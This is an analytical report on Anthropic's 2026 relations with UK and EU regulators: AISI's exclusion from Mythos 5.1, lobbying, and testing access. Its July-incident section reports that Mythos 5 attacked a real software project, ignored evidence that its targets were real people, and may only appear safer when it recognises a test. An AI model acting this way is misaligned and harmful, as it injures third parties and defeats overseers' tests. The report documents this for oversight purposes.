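Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. Mythos users had to join one of two schemes, one for defensive cybersecurity and the other for the life sciences. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quoted the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more US and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

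A week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before its release. Three explanations have since circulated.

**Anthropic bypassed the institute.** Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, attributed the decision to Anthropic, writing that the company had "declined to submit" the model. Ruberry added that people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times found that comparable American organisations did get access and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies.

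The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted a letter, published in September, in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This suggests that Anthropic had not singled out AISI. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic limited access to US organisations, or why that limit should apply to a government body that had tested earlier models before any customer could use them.

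On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quoted a senior American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before its partners received the models.

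Politico's two anonymous sources were that official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the request was made, though nobody has confirmed it on the record.

The request is less clearly connected with Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a detailed version of its report on the Greek news site enikos.gr. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

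### What is the likeliest explanation?

The date of the White House's request would help decide between the accounts, but no one has given it. A request made before 1 September could have caused Anthropic's decision, while a later one could only have prolonged the exclusion.

Two pieces of evidence favour the earlier date. The American official described a standing policy for every new frontier model, which would have included Mythos 5.1. On the day of the release, Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the American government on giving more partners access, so officials were already involved in deciding who could have the model.

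AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, so the policy, if it existed by then, did not stop every British test. The American government may have already finished reviewing Astra and let OpenAI share it. Reviewing Mythos 5.1 may have taken longer because officials wanted time to fix flaws in American systems that the model could expose.

Another possible explanation, which neither side has offered in public, is that AISI did not meet Anthropic's security terms in time. Anthropic had just tightened those terms for outside testers after the summer's incidents, and AISI was still strengthening its test environment at the start of October. But OpenAI trusted AISI with Astra in the same weeks, and a problem with AISI's security would not explain why every organisation outside the United States went without Mythos 5.1.

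Anthropic probably held the model back to suit the American government. This was formally still the company's choice, because it was responding to a request rather than an order. But the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could impose an order within days of a launch, so Anthropic had good reason to take the request seriously. It remains unknown who first proposed limiting the model to American organisations, and whether Anthropic had offered it to AISI before anyone objected.

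Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had been left out of testing before release. But Anthropic had released Claude 3 in 2024 without giving AISI time to test it. The claim may be true of the period after June 2024, when tests of Claude began, but outsiders cannot check. In January 2026, when an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary on models being tested".

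### What did AISI miss?

After most launches, AISI can at least use the new Claude as a customer. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because the model stayed closed to foreign organisations after release. AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1, the public version, but only with its misuse filters in place.

AISI also lost the chance to affect the product. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received non-public versions of its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. It said their findings had led to changes in its defences.

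The omission was awkward because AISI had found in July that Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in its tests, so AISI had as good a reason as almost any outsider to check whether the next version behaved differently.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and could test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the Cabinet Office gave a similar reply, pointing to the test of Astra. Such tests can show roughly how well the best models attack a network, but a test of an OpenAI model reveals little about whether Anthropic's filters hold or how its model behaves unsupervised.

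MPs were not well placed to press the point. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete of 7 September, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. Byrne wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and work, and his letter did not mention Mythos.

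### Did Anthropic withhold a second model in September?

There is little evidence for this. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two models. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) presented the news from the White House as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

That goes further than the Politico report it was based on, which described a request about new models in general and named only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic had withheld. Kelly linked the request to the models launched that week, but the headline said only that the companies "could" withhold them. Neither company had confirmed it when the article appeared.

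AISI may well have had no early access to Opus 5.5. The model came out while the White House policy was apparently in force, and by mid-November AISI had not published a test of it. But AISI does not publish all its tests, so the lack of a published one is weak evidence. Kelly's claim is best treated as an unconfirmed inference.

### The change announced in October

The White House request became public at a bad time for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week to promote AISI at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety. British officials insisted that they were working closely with the Americans.

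By 12 October the position had changed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had worked with the US government and the AI companies for several weeks to "retain" access to powerful models before release. The talks included a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

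The press treated this as the US backing down. The Telegraph, which broke the story, credited Narayan's lobbying. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) described it as reversing a policy that had put White House checks first. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, called it a win for Burnham.

Narayan's own claims were more modest. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan's statement that Britain would retain its access let him announce a success without admitting that any access had been lost.

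Gemini 4 Argon is also a weak example of restored access because it is a Google model, and Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models AISI was testing, and neither government is known to have published the terms of the new arrangement. It is therefore unclear whether the Americans still review each model first, but faster, or whether AISI can now receive models at the same time.

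### Has AISI tested a newer Claude model since?

No test of a newer Claude model is publicly known. By 17 November AISI had published nothing on Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Its only post on a Claude model since the October announcement was an analysis of why Mythos 5 carried out its unauthorised attack in July.

By contrast, AISI published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, less than four weeks after its release. Anthropic may have given AISI a newer model privately, and AISI may yet publish results from recent tests. But until Anthropic or AISI confirms a test, the October announcement shows only that the British government expected to regain access to Claude.

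### Using a model for defence and testing its safety

Organisations want access to Mythos for two different purposes, which reports often treat as one. Some want to use it for cyber defence, to find weaknesses in software or networks before attackers do. Others want to judge the model's safety by studying what damage it could do, whether its filters work and whether it misbehaves.

Defending systems and judging a model's safety require different terms of access. A defender can work with a finished model under the developer's normal conditions, provided the filters don't block legitimate security work. Someone judging safety needs earlier and deeper access, the kind AISI has wanted from developers since 2024. The Glasswing partners mainly had access for defence, while AISI had access for judging safety. AISI got much of what it needed for Mythos 5, but not enough time.

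ENISA's access is harder to classify, because Regnier said that the agency was "testing" Mythos 5 but not what for. The access was probably for defence, or for learning what attackers might soon be able to do, since ENISA's job is to help protect networks and it received the model three months after release, too late to influence the launch. BDM said the access came under Article 55 of the AI Act, which it said lets regulators examine high-risk models directly. This seems to be a mistake, because Article 55 sets out the developer's duties, and the power to evaluate a model belongs to the AI Office, not ENISA.

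| Body | Newest Mythos model it is known to have had | To judge the model's safety | For cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos 5, before release | Yes | Not its main purpose |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, three months after release | No sign of it | Probably |
| AI Office | None | Has the legal power but is not known to have used it | Not its role |

By mid-September the UK and EU authorities had access to the same version of Mythos, but only the British authorities had been able to examine it before release. The British government was also using AI for defence. Narayan said in October that two government pilot projects had helped find more than a thousand vulnerabilities in public systems, though he did not say which company's models they had used.

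A sudden withdrawal also harms testers and users differently. AISI would lose the chance to learn about a new product, but its earlier findings would still be useful. A hospital or power company that had built a model into its defences would lose protection at once. American officials said they made the September request because they wanted to secure American systems before anyone else had the model, so even a foreign tester with no interest in using the model as a tool had to wait.

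### Did signing the Code help the EU?

Nothing on the public record connects Anthropic's signing of the Code of Practice in July 2025 with ENISA's access to Mythos 5 in September 2026. The Code doesn't mention early access for ENISA, and Regnier attributed the access to cooperation with Anthropic, not to a legal duty. The closest provision is the promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access to a model after release, and neither side is known to have relied on it.

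The British experience is the strongest evidence that the Code did not play a large role. Britain had no AI Act and no code for Anthropic to sign, yet AISI received Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 before release, while the EU was still negotiating. Britain's team could test the models well, and its relationship with Anthropic dated back to 2024. Both seem to have mattered more than Anthropic's signing of the Code.

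The timing offers some support for the opposite view. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers less than six weeks before it confirmed that ENISA had the model, and had first used them to question AI developers twelve days before the confirmation. A company facing a regulator with new powers has a reason to cooperate, even with a different EU body. But that pressure would come from the Act, which binds Anthropic whether or not it signs the Code. And since the US order had interrupted the talks, ENISA might have received the model around then anyway.

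The Code might have helped indirectly, by giving Anthropic and EU officials regular contact and a shared vocabulary for discussing dangerous models. If so, it took time. OpenAI had also signed the Code, and ENISA received OpenAI's newest model within a week of release.

Neither the Code nor the Act offers much protection against a decision in Washington. Under the Code, Anthropic must send the AI Office a report when it puts a new model on the European market. While Mythos 5.1 is offered only to American organisations, it is presumably not on that market, so Anthropic would not have to report it and the AI Office would struggle to justify evaluating it. The EU's legal powers are therefore weakest in the situation that most worries its officials, when a very capable model exists but nobody in Europe is allowed to use it.

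## What influence and business has Anthropic gained in London and Brussels?

Anthropic has gained access to senior British politicians, hired a former prime minister and his chief of staff, and supplied Claude for public services. There is little evidence that its official ties won it more favourable laws or rules. Competitors gained many of the same advantages, and sales to governments worldwide bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

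### Lobbying budgets and meetings

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their budgets in a public transparency register. *Lobby League 2026* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl, counted 173 companies and industry associations that each declared at least €1 million a year, for a total of €381.75 million. Technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Meta, accounted for €73 million of this, more than any other industry, according to *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026). These totals cover whole industries, so they do not show what Anthropic spent in Brussels.

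US disclosures allow a closer comparison. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, a record for both. In the next quarter, OpenAI spent $1.2 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Google $3.57 million and Meta $5.99 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic outspent OpenAI but spent far less than the largest technology companies. Its spending in Brussels may not follow the same pattern.

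The European Commission also publishes records of its officials' meetings with lobbyists. In January 2025, when drafting of the Code of Practice was already under way, it extended the publication requirement from about 400 top officials to around 1,500 (Euronews, 2025). The records may also miss some of the lobbying on the Code, because independent experts led the drafting and companies could put their case to them directly.

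The best-documented meeting in Britain was on 24 May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The following month he announced that the three companies had promised early access to their models. Sunak had no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic while in office. Lists of ministers' meetings leave out contact between AISI's researchers and Anthropic's testers, which is probably more frequent.

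### Rishi Sunak and his former chief of staff

In October 2025 Sunak, still an MP, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. That month the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted the outside jobs of former ministers and senior officials, published its advice on the role. According to its *Advice Letter* (2025), Sunak would give the company's leaders his views on economic and geopolitical trends, much like an internal think tank. He would donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

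ACOBA set five conditions. Sunak must never use privileged information from his time in office. The other four lasted for two years after he left office in July 2024:

- He could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic or use his government contacts to help it.
- He could not advise on bids or contracts connected with the government's work.
- He had to keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflicted with his time as prime minister.
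- He could not initiate contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

Sunak took a similar job at Microsoft. Hersey (2025), in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns*, reported that the watchdog, ACOBA, worried that both companies could gain an unfair advantage. In Anthropic's case, it saw "a reasonable concern" that people would think he offered unfair access and influence, especially while governments were deciding how to regulate AI. It noted that he had introduced policies that might be seen as benefiting companies like Anthropic.

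ACOBA did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision Sunak had made specifically about Anthropic, and the government signed its memorandum with the company after he had left office. Sunak said the company wanted him for his background in finance and technology and his understanding of world affairs. He said he would not advise on specific UK policy or have any contact with the government.

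That reply answers the concern about lobbying better than the concern about inside knowledge. Sunak launched AISI and knows how a British government makes decisions about AI, so Anthropic could benefit from his knowledge even if he never lobbies a minister. Giving the money to charity removes his financial motive but doesn't change what Anthropic gets for paying him.

Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former Downing Street chief of staff, had joined Anthropic a few months earlier in a full-time job closer to lobbying. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith, he would work on policy and help the company reach organisations and people across Europe who were interested in its work. He had applied for an advertised post. His only previous contact with Anthropic was at the May 2023 meeting, which he attended as an observer without speaking.

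The Cabinet Office was concerned that he might use his contacts and his knowledge of government contracts to help Anthropic win more contracts. ACOBA therefore barred him, for two years after he left Downing Street, from dealing with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf and from lobbying contacts he had made in other governments to win business for the company. The conditions did not stop him from approaching EU officials he had not dealt with in office. Anthropic hired someone else to handle its relations with the British government.

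ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, days after it published the Sunak letter. The two-year limits on both men ended in the summer of 2026. Parliament's rules still ban MPs and members of the House of Lords from paid lobbying, and neither man is known to have lobbied the government for Anthropic.

Staff moves between AISI and Anthropic would raise a different concern, because a tester who joined Anthropic would know how AISI attacks the company's models, and someone moving the other way might test former colleagues' work. AISI recruits from technology companies, but neither organisation is known to publish figures on staff moving between them.

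### Customers and suppliers

According to the letter on Booth-Smith, the Cabinet Office told ACOBA that DSIT had signed the 2025 memorandum for all government departments "in order to deploy the Claude model", including in the Cabinet Office itself. But the memorandum doesn't mention Claude and commits nobody to using it. The Cabinet Office may have described it carelessly. If officials across government saw it as an invitation to adopt Claude, however, it was worth more to Anthropic than its text suggests.

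ACOBA also wrote that Anthropic was "developing a UK presence" to promote its services, including to the government. The best-known results are the unpaid assistant for GOV.UK and the use of Claude in GOV.UK Chat. Anthropic can point to this work for a national government when selling to other customers, but it is a very small part of the company's business.

Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, reported that contracts with government agencies accounted for less than 1% of annual revenue. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's revenue at $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. If the percentage applied to that period, governments worldwide would have paid Anthropic less than $350 million in total.

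Private customers matter far more. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026). Start-ups and technology companies are a significant part of its customer base. Many European start-ups that build products on models like Claude fear that Anthropic will launch rival products. Anthropic told investors that it might compete with such firms "from time to time" in "select categories". Tech.eu presented this as hopeful news for the start-ups, but the wording leaves Anthropic free to enter any market.

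Anthropic is also a major customer of a British company. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, it agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two cloud providers, Lambda and London-based Nscale, under contracts running to 2033 and 2034. The report did not specify how the money would be divided or where the chips would be, so the deal may bring little construction to Britain. The deal is not publicly connected with the memorandum's infrastructure clause, but a government that wants AI investment has reason to stay on good terms with a company that places such large orders.

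### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US financial regulator on 26 October 2026 and applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. By 11 November it was aiming for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Euronews' *What we know about AI giant Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO plans* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because a company can face legal action for misleading investors, but that threat also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable danger. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, and an expert on share offerings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said that long lists are common. The warnings show what could go wrong, but not how likely Anthropic thinks each problem is.

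Anthropic told investors that AI laws are changing quickly in many countries, which makes it harder to predict how it can develop and sell its models (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It warned that a serious incident involving any developer's model could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also warned that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places to develop faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

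This is more cautious than Anthropic's announcement that it would sign the EU Code, which emphasised the benefits for Europe's economy. A company can consistently support well-designed rules and warn that strict ones might help its competitors, but investors heard much more about the warning.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic warned that its views on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The examples Reuters found in the draft filing all came from Washington. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

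Anthropic warned in the filing that the government could take measures like the June order again. The warning matters a great deal to a European hospital or bank that depends on Claude, because Anthropic responded to that order by turning the models off for every customer. Its good relations with London and Brussels did not prevent the shutdown.

Anthropic acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. Government testers would then have even less time, and AISI had already called its window for testing Fable 5's filters compressed. As thezvi understood the filing, Anthropic would slow its development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the plan does not give AISI or the AI Office any right to take part.

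New shareholders will have limited influence over how much Anthropic cooperates with European officials, even if they object to the cost. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. An independent trust, meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, will generally choose a majority of the board.

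### Did official ties buy influence?

A case would show that a tie to the UK or EU authorities gave Anthropic influence if Anthropic had taken a position before a decision, the outcome matched that position, and there was some reason to think the tie contributed. No known case meets all three conditions.

Anthropic had access to the drafting workshops for the EU Code of Practice, but no change in the drafts is publicly known to have come from the company. It praised the Code only after the experts had finished the text.

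**Powers to block unsafe models.** In June 2026, during its dispute with the Commerce Department, Anthropic said that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Britain, where its ties are closest, still has no such law. In November, MPs called for a regulator with that power, but ministers have not adopted the proposal. This is weak evidence that Anthropic lacks influence in Britain, because it was addressing Washington and is not known to have campaigned for a British law.

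In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow development, the issue he has pressed most publicly. President Trump largely rejected calls for more regulation, and neither the UK nor the EU is known to have introduced a general slowdown since. If Anthropic's ties gave it much influence over national policy, that influence has not yet shown on this issue.

Britain's competition authority investigated Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon and concluded that neither counted as a merger it could review. This was a good result for all three companies. The investigations depended on a legal definition, and there is no known evidence that Anthropic's work with AISI or DSIT affected them.

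California is a useful comparison because Anthropic had no equivalent tie to the state. Lansing (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker one that became law. Both outcomes matched Anthropic's position more closely than most of the European ones have. But other people also wanted those outcomes, so the match does not prove that Anthropic caused them.

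Anthropic may have had more influence by example, since the EU Code requires frameworks similar to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Officials could read the policy and borrow from it without any agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI also had a safety policy, so Anthropic cannot claim all the credit.

Comparing Anthropic with its competitors helps to separate the effects of its ties from the normal advantages of being a leading AI developer.

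| What Anthropic gained | Who else gained something similar | Likely role of an official tie |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with the prime minister in 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None; it came before the ties |
| Memorandum with DSIT | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere | It was itself the tie, and Anthropic was first |
| Workshops on the EU Code | Other leading developers | None known; Anthropic had not yet signed |
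| Sunak as an adviser | Microsoft | None known |
| Contract to build the GOV.UK assistant | No other company known | Possible, through earlier talks with DSIT |
| Supplying the model for GOV.UK Chat | OpenAI, in an earlier version | Unclear; GDS compared several suppliers |
| AISI's help in finding weaknesses before release | OpenAI | Direct result of voluntary testing |

The GOV.UK assistant is the most likely case of Anthropic's ties giving it a commercial advantage, because the company held talks with DSIT before the tender. Without the bids and scores, outsiders cannot tell whether those talks made a difference.

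## Have British or EU officials been able to change what Anthropic does?

British testers have led Anthropic to repair safeguards, and the EU seems to have gained access to a Mythos model for its cybersecurity agency by lobbying. Neither AISI nor the European Commission is known to have stopped or delayed the release of a Claude model. Only the American government has forced Anthropic to withdraw one, through its export order of June 2026.

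### Repairs to safeguards

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that findings by British and American government testers had led to changes in its defences against misuse. In one case, Anthropic said, it restructured its protections in response to their discovery instead of patching a single flaw. Anthropic credited the two governments' testers together, so it is hard to tell how much AISI contributed.

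Narayan's statement to Parliament about "dozens" of weaknesses fixed before release broadly but only partly supports this account. Ministers can ask AISI what it found, but they also want to show that the institute is useful. Neither side has published a list of the fixes. Secrecy makes sense because a detailed description of an old weakness could help an attacker find a similar one, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses were.

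Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June 2026 before AISI had finished testing the model's filters, which showed the limits of AISI's influence. Anthropic may have strengthened the filters afterwards, but neither organisation is known to have published a follow-up.

### After the July incident

AISI's discovery in July 2026 that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project had more visible consequences. Anthropic then tightened its rules for outside testers and raised its published rating of alignment risk. But Anthropic had itself found three break-ins in the same weeks, and it did not say how much AISI's discovery had contributed to either decision.

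AISI and Anthropic also investigated why the attack happened, and both published their analyses on 23 October. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic reran the test from a particular point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Because the other models rarely attacked under similar conditions, the test's instructions alone are less likely to explain the attack.

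AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it could cause harm but carried on. In its private reasoning, it frequently treated real targets as simulated.

It is disputed whether developers have since fixed the fault. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Developers have made progress on a problem that AISI exposed if training explains the improvement, but models that merely recognised the test might still attack real people elsewhere.

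### Results in Brussels

The EU's clearest success was gaining access to Mythos. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May 2026, after the EU had lobbied for it. The two sides then spent months arguing about the type and scope of the access. The Commission has confirmed that ENISA received Mythos 5, but only Bloomberg reports that lobbying prompted the offer. The success was also partial, because ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1.

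There is no sign yet that the AI Office's formal questions have changed Anthropic's behaviour. The Office sent the first on 29 August, two days before Anthropic announced its new rules for testers, so Anthropic must have prepared most of those rules earlier. Neither side has published an answer to the Office's November question about what Anthropic had changed.

New laws have at least changed Anthropic's compliance documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers manipulation, which the main thresholds in its own policy do not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cited the two documents as evidence that a company will write one for the law and another "for real". That is a little harsh, because Anthropic has said openly that it keeps some legal requirements separate. Still, a regulator can get a company to write a new document without changing what its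 engineers do.

### Did officials cause the delay of November 2026?

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed work on its next generation of models. The delay was to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Some headlines wrongly described it as a delayed release. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks.

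Anthropic wanted the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

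Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month before announcing it, although the timing of the announcement could suggest that the British government was involved, because Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had spoken to Amodei two days earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, pointed out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned postponing pretraining "for more than a month". Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He is not known to have credited officials in London or Brussels.

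The AI Office may have influenced the delay indirectly. In August it had asked leading developers how they protected their models, and better security was one of Anthropic's two reasons for the delay. But no evidence connects the decision with those questions, and Anthropic had plenty of its own reasons to prevent theft.

Tech Trenches also doubted whether anyone outside Anthropic could confirm that a delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original schedule. The prospectus makes the claim more credible, because misleading investors carries legal risk. METR, the research organisation that has had staff inside Anthropic since October, may be able to check it. The delay had little immediate effect on customers, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

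| Change at Anthropic | Part played by officials | Who reports it | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards repaired before release | British and American testers found weaknesses | Anthropic | Narayan, in general terms |
| Stricter rules for outside cyber tests, August 2026 | AISI reported the July incident, but Anthropic had incidents of its own | Anthropic | Both published the incidents; nobody has confirmed AISI's influence on the rules |
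| Higher rating of alignment risk, September 2026 | Same as above | Anthropic | None known |
| ENISA offered access to Mythos, May 2026 | EU lobbied for access | Bloomberg | Commission confirmed the access, but is not known to have confirmed the reason for the offer |
| Pretraining postponed to January 2027 | None known | Anthropic | None from outside the company |

### What officials know about Meta

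Officials appear to know much more about Anthropic's models than about Meta's. AISI has read Mythos 5's private reasoning and attacked the final version of Fable 5's filters. No comparably detailed AISI report on an unreleased Meta model is publicly known.

The EU Code of Practice commits Anthropic, but not Meta, to giving the AI Office detailed reports. The Commission has not published what either company has supplied, so outsiders cannot tell how much less the AI Office knows about Meta than about Anthropic.

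Meta's downloadable models partly make up for the gap. AISI can run such a model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and test it for as long as it likes without Meta's permission. But it can't start until everyone else can download the model too, and it can't do this with models that Meta keeps on its own servers.

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has been more open with METR, a private evaluator that, unlike the AI Office, has no legal powers over it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents inside an AI company might act against the company's intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

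When a company lets outside testers examine its models, the public also learns more bad news about the company. Much of what people know about Mythos 5's misconduct comes from AISI's tests and Anthropic's own disclosures. Less is publicly known about Meta's models, but that does not show that they behave better, and Kumari mentioned a similar incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model.

### Should Anthropic have to let AISI test its models?

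The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised this kind of testing in 2024 because a tester that needs a company's consent can lose access when it matters most. The Commons business committee raised the same problem in November 2026, two months after AISI was left without access to Mythos 5.1. The lack of access had caused concern in Whitehall and AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Ticong.

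A tester that depends on a developer could also be less willing to criticise it. Researchers and evaluators fear that developers can influence independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. AISI relies on Anthropic for a private interface that it uses in its tests, and Anthropic published some of AISI's findings on Mythos 5 in the model's system card.

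Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, was tactful about the loss of Mythos 5.1. In the parts of his letter to MPs that Kelly quoted, he did not criticise Anthropic. He wrote that AISI was "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic" and had "long-standing arrangements" for testing. He had good reason to be tactful if he hoped to receive the next model.

But AISI has made serious problems public. It published a detailed account of Mythos 5's conduct a week after discovering it, less than three months before Anthropic filed its share prospectus. The record supports the worry about losing access more than the worry about self-censorship, though outsiders would not know about any findings AISI withheld.

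The Commons committee wants a separate regulator that could block models. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, argued more broadly in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should find out exactly what data goes into these models, "shouldn't need their permission" to look, and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

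Amodei now supports compulsory testing too, although his proposal is for American law. Under the plan Mathur described, government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the most advanced models. Regulators could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if they judged the risks unacceptable. Amodei's support makes it harder to argue that legal powers would offend Anthropic and end its cooperation. thezvi agreed that outside testing was necessary but pointed out that the major developers already test their models. In thezvi's view, the unsolved problem is how to give the tests "teeth".

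One argument for voluntary access is that it let AISI start testing Claude in 2024 without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. By 2026 Anthropic was giving AISI information and tools that no British law required. Trust can also lead a company to share things that are hard to specify in a statute, such as an engineer's warning about a weakness the testers had not thought to look for. A company that receives a legal demand is more likely to pass it to its lawyers and supply only what the wording requires.

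The EU's experience supports this argument up to a point. As of early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced any conclusions from the answers to its August questions, and lawyers were arguing about whether the Act covered Anthropic's incidents. AISI had reviewed all 122 runs of its July tests within a week, but the comparison is not entirely fair because AISI was examining its own records. The AI Office had also reportedly been dissatisfied with voluntary disclosure.

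Legal powers and cooperation can coexist. Bank supervisors can compel a bank to answer their questions, and some also work alongside its staff every day. If a separate regulator had the power to demand access to a model, AISI could keep its informal relationship with Anthropic, and the regulator could step in if Anthropic refused. Developers might tell AISI less if they expected its findings to reach the regulator, but they would also gain less by refusing to cooperate.

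A British law requiring testing would not have helped in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in the country. Such a law would be most useful for public models such as Fable, because Anthropic would lose British customers if it refused testing.

### Do the embedded evaluators include AISI?

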